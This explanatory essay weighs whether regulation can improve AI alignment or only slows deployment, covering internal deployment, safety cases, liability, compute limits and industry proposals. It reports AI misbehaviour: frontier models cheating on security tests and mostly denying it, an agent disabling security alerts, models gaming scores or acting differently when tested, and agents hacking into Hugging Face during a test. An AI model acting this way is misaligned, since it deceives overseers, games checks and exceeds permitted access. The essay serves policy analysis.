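# Can government regulation improve the odds of solving AI alignment, or does it only slow deployment?

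## What regulation would have to change to affect alignment

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, even when nobody is checking it. It differs from capability, which is what a system can do, whatever its goals. A few companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable models, and governments disagree about how far the law should constrain them. Much of that disagreement concerns fraud, privacy and jobs. A narrower dispute is over whether regulation can make very capable systems more likely to be aligned, or whether it only delays products without helping to solve the technical problem.

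### A system that passes its tests and has the wrong goal

In the standard example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an AI agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and picks up a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent received a reward of 10 for picking up the coin and no reward for anything else. It learned by trial and error, so moves that led to reward became more frequent. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably and would have got full marks on any test made up of similar levels.

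Then the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran competently to the right-hand end, but it generally went straight past the coin. It had learned something like "go right", which in training earned exactly the same reward as "get the coin". Its skills were fine, and so was the reward, which was given only for getting the coin. A second team repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same result.

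Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent pursue it far more reliably. But somebody first had to notice that the coin and the wall could be in different places, and then build levels where they were. That is easy in a game with one coin, but for a system that writes software and operates other programs, nobody can list all the pairs of goals that training failed to distinguish.

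Sometimes the reward itself is flawed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an experiment in which AI systems that learned from feedback became more persuasive to the people checking their answers, though the answers were no more accurate.

Bengio and colleagues call alignment "an open scientific problem", and events later in 2026 gave no reason to revise that. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that all five frontier models it had checked for cheating on computer-security tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that an agent told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, had disabled security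 alerts because it read the instruction as covering them too.

That case appears in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which also acknowledges the limits of testing. Nobody can put a model into every situation it might meet, so developers rely on samples, and a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Models do not always behave better in tests, though. In one OpenAI study, models that often guessed at a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also did better in real use, so the tests give some information about real behaviour. OpenAI does not claim that the evidence lasts, and confidence earned on one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

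In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind*, an essay on the company's website, that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, attributed the same position to OpenAI itself.

### Time, monthly progress and uptake

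Nobody yet knows how to certify that a system is aligned, so a law has to affect alignment indirectly. It can change the time remaining before dangerous capability arrives, the amount of alignment progress researchers make each month, and uptake, meaning the share of developers who apply what researchers already know. The two levers named in Pachocki's essay are strengthening alignment work, which affects monthly progress, and coordinating to slow development, which affects the time remaining.

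Suppose, for example, that researchers must solve 60 problems before anyone can safely run a dangerously capable system, that such a system is 20 months away, and that researchers solve two problems a month. They will have solved only 40 when it arrives.

| Invented case | Months available | Problems solved per month | Solved on arrival (60 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Rule adds 12 months, research continues | 32 | 2 | 64 |
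| Rule adds 12 months, research stalls | 32 | 2 for 20 months, then 0 | 40 |
| Rule adds no time, research speeds up | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Rule adds 3 months, compliance takes a quarter of researchers' time | 23 | 1.5 | 34.5 |

The two 12-month delays are legally identical. In the first, researchers use the extra year and pass the mark. In the second, the remaining problems show up only in models more capable than the delay allows, so researchers have nothing to work on during the extra year. Much of the argument over slowing AI down is about which case is closer to the truth. The last two rows show that a rule can help without delaying anything, and that a rule can cause a delay and still leave researchers with less done than they would have with no regulation.

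The list of 60 problems simplifies real alignment research, where the number of problems to solve may grow as models improve. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them.

The chance that developers will apply alignment solutions has to be estimated separately from the chance that the solutions exist. Suppose the 64 solutions exist and four developers reach dangerous capability. If each has a 90% chance of applying the solutions, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At 99% each, it is about 96%. This difference matters most if a single misaligned system is enough to do the damage, which is disputed. If so, a rule that covers the last careless developer could help more than another year of research.

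A developer might hold back on alignment because it can require extra money or time, or reduce a system's performance (the "alignment tax"). Bengio and colleagues note that a company which delays a model for further testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Nobody has measured well how unevenly developers apply known remedies today. The security company Gray Swan compared how often leading models game a task to get a higher score, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives results from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One would expect such a spread if some developers applied known remedies and others did not, but differences in the kind of model could also produce it.

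A rule improves the odds if it raises the chance that researchers solve enough of the alignment problem in time and that every developer with a dangerous system uses the solutions. A rule can make one of these more likely and the other less likely, so only its net effect on the chance of both counts. The date when customers get a product is not part of this test.

### Rules on release and rules on training

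That omission matters because many AI rules start to apply when a company offers a model to the public. Deployment, meaning putting a trained model to use, starts earlier, inside the company that made it. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Some models may never be released.

If a regulator holds up the release of a finished model for a year and does nothing else, the company's engineers can still use that model to write code, run experiments and help train its successor. They can then use the successor in the same way without releasing it. Customers wait a year, but dangerous capability may arrive almost as soon as it would have without the delay, because it depends on the work going on inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal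 use as "upstream" of public products because a company's choices about its internal systems determine which products exist later, and when.

AI agents are already speeding up AI research, though they are far from automating it. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August 2026 was the highest since it began counting in January 2025, and that several internal teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now handle much of that work. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Companies can get this speedup without releasing the models they use. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying a report by the news site Axios, describes unreleased models at OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic as far more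 capable than the public ones.

Internal versions can also be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper observe that companies often run models internally without the training that makes public versions refuse harmful requests, and may let them change experimental code or launch training runs. A rule that applies only at release could therefore ensure that every released product uses safety methods, yet miss the systems where those methods matter most.

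Release rules can also affect the other quantities. Sales pay for chips and data centres, so a company that cannot sell may have to train its next model later. A company that wants to sell may also do alignment work it would otherwise have skipped, and some of that work will carry over to its internal systems. But outsiders can examine a model only if it is released, so a rule that keeps it inside the company could lower monthly progress by cutting off user reports and independent research.

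A rule on training or internal use directly affects capability research. It is harder to enforce than a rule on product launches, because a regulator cannot see a model running on a company's own servers. There may also be no clear moment to regulate. Kwon and Casper describe internal models that staff continuously adjust and connect to more and more tools, with no single step at which experiment turns into use. Legal definitions are another obstacle. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 counts a model as deployed only once someone outside the developer has access to it, and Pistillo treats how far the European Union's AI Act covers internal use as an open question.

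### The instruments

Governments have several tools for all this, and they act on different quantities.

Disclosure rules require a developer to publish, or file with a regulator, what it knows about its models and how it manages their risks. They prohibit nothing. If they work, they do so by letting outsiders learn from what is disclosed and by exposing neglect. Kwon and Casper warn that when a rule requires only summaries, the regulator has to take the company's word for their contents. Incident reporting requires a developer to notify an authority within a fixed time after something goes seriously wrong. It reveals failures but little about the ordinary operations that led up to them. In a third-party audit, an independent body checks the models or the developer's practices itself.

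Licensing requires a developer to get permission before it trains, uses or releases a model, so its effect depends heavily on which of those steps requires a licence. The applicant might have to submit a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Liability makes a developer pay for harm after its system has caused it, which should give developers a financial reason to be cautious. But Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing liability law fits AI well, because victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice and several companies may share responsibility for it.

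Limits on compute cap the chips, data centres or electricity that a developer may use to train or run models. Limits on pace restrict how fast capability may grow, and can include a temporary stop. These limits are the most direct ways to gain time. They need careful drafting, because a developer can now raise a model's performance by using more compute when the model runs, which a cap on training alone would not cover. Agreements between states commit governments to impose any of the measures above on their own developers, so that a company cannot escape a rule by moving and a cautious country does not fall behind.

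A government can fund alignment research whether or not it regulates AI. Grants to researchers can raise monthly progress without requiring companies to do anything. If the extra progress in the table's fourth row came from a grant, it would be an argument for grants rather than for regulation.

Supporters of regulation argue that well-designed rules can improve the odds by giving researchers more time they can use, speeding up alignment research, or making careless developers adopt the practices careful ones already follow. Opponents argue that rules mostly delay products and take up researchers' effort, and may make AI less safe by helping developers who care less about safety get ahead. A third group thinks no country's rules can do much alone, because rivals will carry on, and that only limits that competing countries share and can verify would change the outcome.

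## The view that rules can raise the odds

People who hold this view usually start by arguing that making AI safe takes time. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that at each stage of AI development, researchers need enough time to make sure the next stage will be safe, and that they fail if they don't get it. AI systems may take over much of the alignment research, but they will need time too. Carlsmith complains that opponents of slowing down rarely say what they would do if survival depended on it.

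A worried company could slow down without a government requiring it, so the case for law rests largely on the reasons companies give for not slowing down on their own.

### Removing the penalty for caution

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. The letter says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

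Suppose three companies are each six months from finishing a dangerously capable model, and one wants to spend three more months checking its own. It will lose customers, investors and perhaps staff to the other two, which will finish unchecked models on the original date. If a law requires all three companies to spend the same three months on checks, every model gets checked and no company falls behind the others. The delay is still an alignment tax on each company, but no rival can win business by avoiding it.

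Carlsmith thinks that solving problems like this, where private actors will not coordinate by default, is one of the basic reasons for having a state. He also thinks the incentives may be better than people assume. A catastrophe would hurt the company that caused it, so a developer that knew its rivals were holding back might prefer to hold back as well. In that case a law would work mostly by assuring each developer that the others were holding back. The government would have to use force only against a developer that did not believe in the danger, and that developer would not join a voluntary agreement anyway.

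Anthropic's recent behaviour fits this account. In November 2026 the company adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for a law covering all frontier developers. The difference would make sense if a company will accept more delay when its rivals must accept it too. But Anthropic may also have wanted to start with a short wait, which Amodei has said could get longer.

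### Promises that companies can withdraw

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a public pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which seemed to make a law less necessary. The pledge was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026; Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, 2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

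The new condition is a strong example for supporters of regulation because it makes Anthropic's caution depend on how close its rivals are, the problem the letter's signers described five months later. This can happen without bad faith. A pledge to pause is easy to keep while no model triggers it, and hardest to keep when one does and a rival is just behind. Anthropic's leaders were able to rewrite the policy themselves, which they could not have done with a statute.

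A second promise seems to have weakened in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and OpenAI followed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the commitment but writes that neither company has delivered full employee-like access. He thinks the promise is hard to keep because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

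Amodei agrees that voluntary action is not enough, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his reason that a single company refusing to comply could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is for aviation and medicines. He also calls Anthropic's current voluntary measures experiments and not permanent commitments. One such measure, reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), is a delay in training the company's next model until at least January.

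Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive that unrestrained competition is dangerous and that regulation changes what the market rewards. But he points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and he objects to letting its chief executive set the pace. This is an argument for having a government write the rules, though the government would still depend on the companies for much of its technical information.

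### Making the next step wait for evidence

A law that requires a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Carlsmith thinks that if a company's work carries a meaningful risk of killing everyone, its safety cases should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He also thinks it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the company has met clear standards.

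Requiring companies to have a safety case approved before they proceed could increase alignment research as well as caution. Imagine a company that wants its new model to help design the next one. In its safety case, the company claims that the model will not sabotage that work, and cites tests in which the model had the chance to do so and did not. The assessor replies that the model may have recognised the tests. The company cannot go ahead until it has an answer, so a reliable way of detecting test recognition is worth a lot of money to it. If each month of waiting costs $500 million (an invented figure), a method that brings approval forward by two months is worth $1 billion. Without the rule, the same method is worth only what customers would pay for it or what the company would spend on it out of moral concern.

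The requirement might also change which designs companies choose. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives several examples. A company could avoid training a model against its own written reasoning, so that people can still use that reasoning to monitor it. It could pay for closer monitoring of the models it uses internally, or name a person with the authority to withdraw one that misbehaves. Companies might even agree to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, because each company's assessed risk would fall.

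All this depends on when the company has to make its safety case. A safety case required only before release would not cover most of the internal use described earlier. Amodei's November proposal would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges a gap in the incentive created by a safety-case rule. A company needs a good enough case for its current model, so it gains much less from research that will matter three models later, though alignment may depend on that research. The rule would not fund this work, but public grants could.

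### Knowledge that companies would keep private

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models used a previously unknown software flaw in trying to reach the internet and concluded that Hugging Face might have solutions to the test. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) urges every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

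A company can only do that if it hears about the incident. This attack had an outside victim, so it was hard to hide. If agents did something similar entirely within their developer's own servers, the developer would have good reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure could bring embarrassment and lawsuits, and rivals would learn from the incident. An incident-reporting law requires the developer to disclose it anyway. If the regulator passes on what it learns, four other companies can check for the same fault before it causes an incident of their own.

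Audits can find problems that never become incidents. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to examine both a company's training process and its finished models, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. The AI Futures Project wants companies to disclose how they divide their compute and whether they have trained models to look safer than they are. Several companies already voluntarily give information to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, for its Frontier Risk Report, but the report contains no numerical estimates of risk.

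Mowshowitz likes the risk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, though he finds them alarming in places. But he can't see how to specify a required report that an unwilling company could not game. Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's AI law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. An audit can also stay confidential, and then the rest of the field learns nothing from it, so a rule has to require publication if it is to speed up alignment research elsewhere.

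### Liability

Liability is meant to give companies a financial reason to take precautions. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. On average, it prevents $100 million of harm. A company that doesn't have to pay for the harm saves $50 million by skipping the precaution, but a company that does would be $50 million worse off on average. The regulator doesn't need to know which precaution is best, which is an advantage in a field where the techniques change every few months.

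If the company is worth only $3 billion, it cannot pay more than that in damages. The precaution then saves it $30 million on average, so it has no financial reason to spend the $50 million. The problem is worst for the accidents that worry supporters most, because nobody could collect damages after a loss of human control over AI. Amodei wants developers to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and does not want compliance with an AI law to shield them. But he does not think liability alone would ensure safety, and Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

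### What the letter and the essays ask of governments

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the signers ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signers do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that many signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. The letter also does not mention licences, safety cases or liability, and the signers disagree about what should come next. The Decoder reported that John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wants the companies to start designing mechanisms before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction. OpenAI's official response,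 quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but weak evidence that they support any particular law.

Amodei had already gone further in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for risks including loss of control and automated AI research. His September essay set out three steps. First, companies would host embedded evaluators, and he called on governments to make the other frontier developers match Anthropic's commitment. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wrote that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support,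 presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align their models, and wants outsiders to confirm that they have. The essay does not call for a halt to training. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also doubts that legislators will act quickly. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him urging companies to set standards among themselves in the meantime.

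By late November, Amodei had outlined a statute in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and a general power to pace the frontier. The law would apply only to frontier developers. According to Diario TI's summary, regulators could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. During the 60-to-90-day wait, a company could not use a much more capable model to help develop its successors, except for safety work. An expert agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could not pass one without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds, so nobody can yet estimate how much time they would add.

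He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Others want a pause or stricter measures. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, told his followers that blog posts are nice but laws are better, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

### The AI Futures Project's plans for slowing US developers

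The AI Futures Project offers more detail on how a slowdown might work under US law alone. Its members describe four options and would start with the simplest. They put the proposals together in about a week and call them tentative.

The government could temporarily stop companies from training new models by requiring them to spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers. Companies would keep their income, and the rule would be fairly simple for an auditor to check. But a company could stockpile data for later training, and its human engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

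Under a looser version, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capability. Customers could help a company get around this limit, for example by generating training data and selling it back, so companies would have to agree not to buy such data or train on customers' use. Auditors with extensive internal access would check compliance.

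The safety share raises a harder problem, because a regulator often cannot tell safety research from capability research. The group would require the company to publish the code and results from that share of compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used it for capability research would then pay for the work and give its competitors results it might otherwise have kept private. But researchers may avoid using the company's best models and code in experiments they have to publish, which could make the safety work less relevant. The group would therefore start at about 5% and raise the share if this worked.

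An alternative to these shares is a minimum age for models. Companies could use a model in their research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. Amodei's waiting period works on the same principle but is much shorter. A minimum age would have more effect the faster AI was improving itself, so people who doubt that rapid self-improvement is coming would have less reason to object. It would also delay when a model capable of sabotage could help build its successor.

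The group would prefer a cap on risk, if a government could run it well. Independent assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a legal maximum. A fixed share of compute adds most of its time early, while models are still fairly weak. A risk cap would slow companies more when the danger was greater and AI systems could do more of the alignment research.

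To show how the cap might work, the group invents assessments for the takeoff period, the time between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. In this example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI systems irreversibly take control. The cap lowers that chance to around 40% while the US stays ahead of China. The group says this means an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month, spread over three frontier companies.

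These figures are the authors' judgments, given "for the sake of example", and are not based on any experiment or historical record. Readers can still check the arithmetic. The table below assumes that each company adds the same independent risk every month.

| Case | Length of takeoff | Monthly risk per company | Total risk, three companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 months | 2.5% | 75% |
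| Cap, no extra time | 18 months | 1% | 42% |
| Cap, one extra year | 30 months | 1% | 60% |
| Lower cap, one extra year | 30 months | 0.57% | 40% |

The group's 1% monthly limit is consistent with its 40% figure if the takeoff lasts no longer than it would have at full speed. But the cap is partly meant to gain time, and each additional month adds risk. If the takeoff lasts a year longer, the monthly limit has to fall to a little under 0.6% to keep the total risk the same. A regulator who watched only the monthly figure could approve every month and still allow a much larger total risk than intended.

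The group acknowledges that even the improved result is alarming. US aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour, whereas this proposal would allow a one-in-a-hundred chance each month of something far worse than a plane crash. The group picked a target it thought the US could reach alone. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, so domestic rules could gain about a year at most. Its international proposal, Plan A, aims to gain much more time.

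The group also lists ways the cap could fail. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates. Competent assessors might not exist, or the government might ignore them. A government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a fixed share of compute that applies equally to everyone. A badly run cap might displace simpler rules that are harder to game.

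### When nobody can write the safety case

This argument assumes that developers can produce the evidence the law requires, but nobody can yet do so convincingly for a very capable model. Testing has the limits that OpenAI acknowledges, and researchers have no accepted way to read a model's goals from its internal workings. Opponents can fairly ask why the law should require a document that no engineer could honestly sign.

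Supporters reply that the rule then stops a company from taking the next step until it can show that the step is safe enough. Carlsmith's proposal would have this effect, because it would make going ahead without certification illegal. Amodei's thresholds would too, if an agency used them to block training when safety had not kept up. The company could keep selling its existing models and could return whenever it had better evidence. Supporters prefer stopping development only when evidence is missing to pausing it on a fixed date, because such a pause might come too early or end too soon.

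This is a good answer to the objection that the rule would be useless. It also means supporters of safety cases cannot present them as mere paperwork. If alignment proves very hard, a strict requirement becomes an indefinite ban on more capable models, which would delay medicines and reduce incomes. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would recognise that point.

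A stop would also put the assessors under enormous pressure. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would argue that a weak safety case was good enough, and officials worried about China might agree. The AI Futures Project's risk cap partly avoids this problem by requiring a risk estimate below a set level rather than proof of safety. But assessors have no record of past AI takeovers to check their estimates against, and if the cap were 1%, a mistaken estimate of 0.9% would let the company continue.

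## The view that rules only slow AI or make it less safe

Opponents of AI safety rules often conflate two claims. The first is that rules delay products but have no effect on alignment, because researchers learn no more about controlling AI than they would have anyway. The second is that rules make a dangerous misaligned system more likely than if governments had done nothing.

The two claims partly depend on opposite assumptions. If companies evade a rule, it won't help with alignment, but it won't take up much of their researchers' time either, because a rule can only do harm if it changes what somebody does. An opponent who believes both claims therefore has to explain which rules companies will evade and which they will obey with bad results.

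Some opponents also say that alignment researchers need to work on the newest models, or that a pause would end in a sudden jump in capability. The arguments from government failure rest on how legislatures and agencies tend to behave, and don't depend on either claim.

### Safety researchers on the wrong problem

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an online essay from around 2023, uses four short stories to argue that regulation can do harm. In the first, Alice works on the alignment team of an AI company. A regulator won't let the company launch a model because it is slightly worse than the last one at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Alice thinks this hardly matters. She is worried about capabilities that the standard safety checks may have missed, and has spent two months looking for them. Her manager tells her to drop the search and fix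 the face recognition or lose her job.

In a hypothetical case, Congress passes AI rules, and a later invention makes them obsolete. Everyone at an AI company knows the rules are out of date, but nobody has begun to change them. Lawmakers have therefore targeted the wrong risk, and the law keeps that target in place while AI continues to develop.

The author calls the stories archetypes and does not expect all of them to come true. This story contains little real-world evidence, only a mention of the boards that approve research on human subjects and a remark that there are nearly as many theories of AI safety as there are theorists. The remark is the better argument, because if experts disagree this much about what safety requires, a legislature that writes one theory into law has a good chance of picking a wrong one.

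But Alice's superiors were already irritated with her search before her manager ended it, so without a regulator they might have launched the model sooner and given her something else to do. A company can also hire separate staff for compliance, so the damage depends on how scarce alignment researchers are. Lawmakers can leave face recognition out of a law about catastrophic risk, as Amodei's proposal for frontier developers would presumably do.

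Even a narrow law would skew some safety work toward the risks it covers in detail. If it required detailed tests for help with biological weapons but little testing for deception, companies would put their effort into the biological weapons tests. Requiring a safety case gives the developer more freedom to choose its evidence, but the outcome then depends on the assessor's theory of safety.

### Laws that take longer than a model generation

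Governments could fix Alice's problem by updating the rules quickly, but a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's pacing proposals explained why the US might not manage it. No existing statute mentions limits on training runs or on how companies divide their compute. A president could try the Defense Production Act, but Congress designed it to increase factory output, and the Supreme Court recently rejected a president's attempt to extend another emergency law to tariffs.

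Congress would then have to pass a new law and fund an agency to run it. The agency would publish a draft rule, collect comments, answer them in writing and publish a final version. The commenter says this routinely takes 12 to 24 months. Companies could sue, and a single judge could suspend the rule during the case. The commenter estimates that the whole process would take four to six years, but the AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will fully automate coding in June 2028.

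These are one reader's estimates, and at least one supporting figure is wrong. The commenter says Dodd-Frank, the US banking law, came about 15 months after the financial collapse. The gap was actually 22 months, from Lehman Brothers' failure in September 2008 to President Obama's signing of the law in July 2010, which helps the commenter's case.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, if a rule took effect four years after it was drafted, the models then in use would handle tasks more than 100 times as long as models could when it was written.

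Another commenter replied that federal bills can go from draft to signature in days in an emergency, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the COVID-19 pandemic. That is a good answer on speed, but a bill that Congress writes in a week, just after a disaster, is the kind most likely to target the wrong risk. A third commenter wanted supporters to draft the bill now, so that it is ready when an incident creates the political will. Congress could also let an agency adjust technical thresholds without a new statute each time.

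The slowness of lawmaking is therefore still a serious objection to creating regulation from scratch and to putting technical details in a statute. But it supports only the claim that rules have no effect, because alignment researchers carry on as they would have anyway while Congress debates a law.

### Four kinds of rule and their faults

*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, November 2023) describes two ways in which a rule, like an AI system, can be misaligned. It can fail to reduce the harm it targets (regulatory mismatch) or undermine something else that society values (value conflict). The group, mostly at Stanford University, examined disclosure, registration, licensing and audits. A longer law-review article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), gives more of the evidence. Both cover bias and privacy as well as catastrophic risk, so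 only some of their criticisms bear on alignment.

A disclosure rule can require information that nobody has. A law might require a developer to explain how its model reaches an answer, or to list the model's risks in advance, and researchers cannot reliably do either for large models. Even simple disclosure rules can fail. In 2020, an executive order told US federal agencies to publish lists of the AI they used, and at most half of the agencies known to use AI did so. Customs and Border Protection at first left out the face recognition it uses on travellers.

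According to the law-review article, disclosure works best when readers can understand the information, act on it and check it. Checking is especially hard for alignment, because a developer may not know what goals its model has learned. Disclosure can still reveal incidents, test results and how a company responded to them.

Registration means filing information with the government, often with a ban on using unregistered models. Legislators must define which models are covered. Training compute is easy to specify in a law, but smaller models keep catching up with larger ones, and developers can make a model more capable after training by connecting it to new tools. Companies may also ignore the rule. In one sample of US clinical trials, almost 55% broke federal reporting requirements. Sponsors risked penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing anyone.

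The same article cites contrary evidence that hedge funds misreported less after registration became compulsory. It also raises the concern that regulators could not keep up with the 120,000 models then on Hugging Face. That concern matters much less for a rule covering a handful of frontier developers, because an agency could examine their models one by one.

To license AI models, a regulator needs a standard they must meet. Crash tests for cars work because engineers know what cars are for and how they usually crash. A general-purpose AI model has no single task, so a regulator cannot easily design a test that resembles its use. Developers also change models often, and someone has to decide which changes need a new licence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to approve some future changes to medical AI in advance, but a general-purpose model could change in many more ways.

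The FDA's median time to review a drug application fell from 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992 to 10.1 months for standard applications by 2018, but researchers found that the agency may have saved the time by relying on less evidence. An AI regulator under pressure to keep up with new models could do the same. Licensing could also make AI less safe if it kept independent researchers away from models whose flaws they would have found.

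Guha and colleagues warn that audits may become rubber stamps when standards are loose and the company being audited pays the auditor. They propose that the government supervise the auditors, as the US has done with accounting firms since the Enron scandal. They also recommend a system for reporting harmful AI behaviour. This would need relatively little government expertise, which is an advantage because fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs were going into government.

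Most of these faults are reasons to expect a rule to achieve little, and only a few, such as the loss of independent research, suggest that AI would become more dangerous. The group's remedies are themselves regulation, so its work is a case for better-designed rules and against rushing into licences.

### Careful companies, careless companies and the military

Steven Koonin, a former US energy official, accepts in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but he doubts they can control its development. He argues that anyone can read the methods for building advanced AI and buy or rent chips, so limits on development bind only those willing to comply. Bank supervisors have power because banks need charters and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or publish its model.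 Koonin uses the phrase "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution" for rules that slow only Western developers.

Koonin thinks a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account. That may be enough to build a capable model, but only a few companies train the most capable ones, and they need enormous data centres. The Institute for Progress shares his concern about China but thinks the US may already be able to enforce limits at home through the threat of legal action. Koonin's argument is much stronger against a country that hopes to control AI everywhere than against one that wants to change what its own frontier developers do.

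A badly written rule can also penalise caution among companies in the same country. Suppose a law delays any developer that finds signs of deception in its model. A company that runs 100 kinds of test will probably find more signs than a company that runs five, so it will wait longer, and both companies have a reason not to look for deception. Regulators could avoid this by having outsiders run the same tests on every company, which is one argument for embedded evaluators.

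In the second story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, Barbara and Brian ask a regulator for a large amount of compute for an experiment on how models work internally. The regulator refuses, but approves huge training runs for two leading AI companies and for the defence contractors Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the contractors know the officials and their usual requests suit the application forms. When Brian protests that Congress created the agency to prevent extinction, Barbara replies that "it has procedures" and that he shouldn't expect a bureaucracy to have goals.

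The author's real-world example is American environmental law, whose exemptions speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable energy projects. A closer example is the European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

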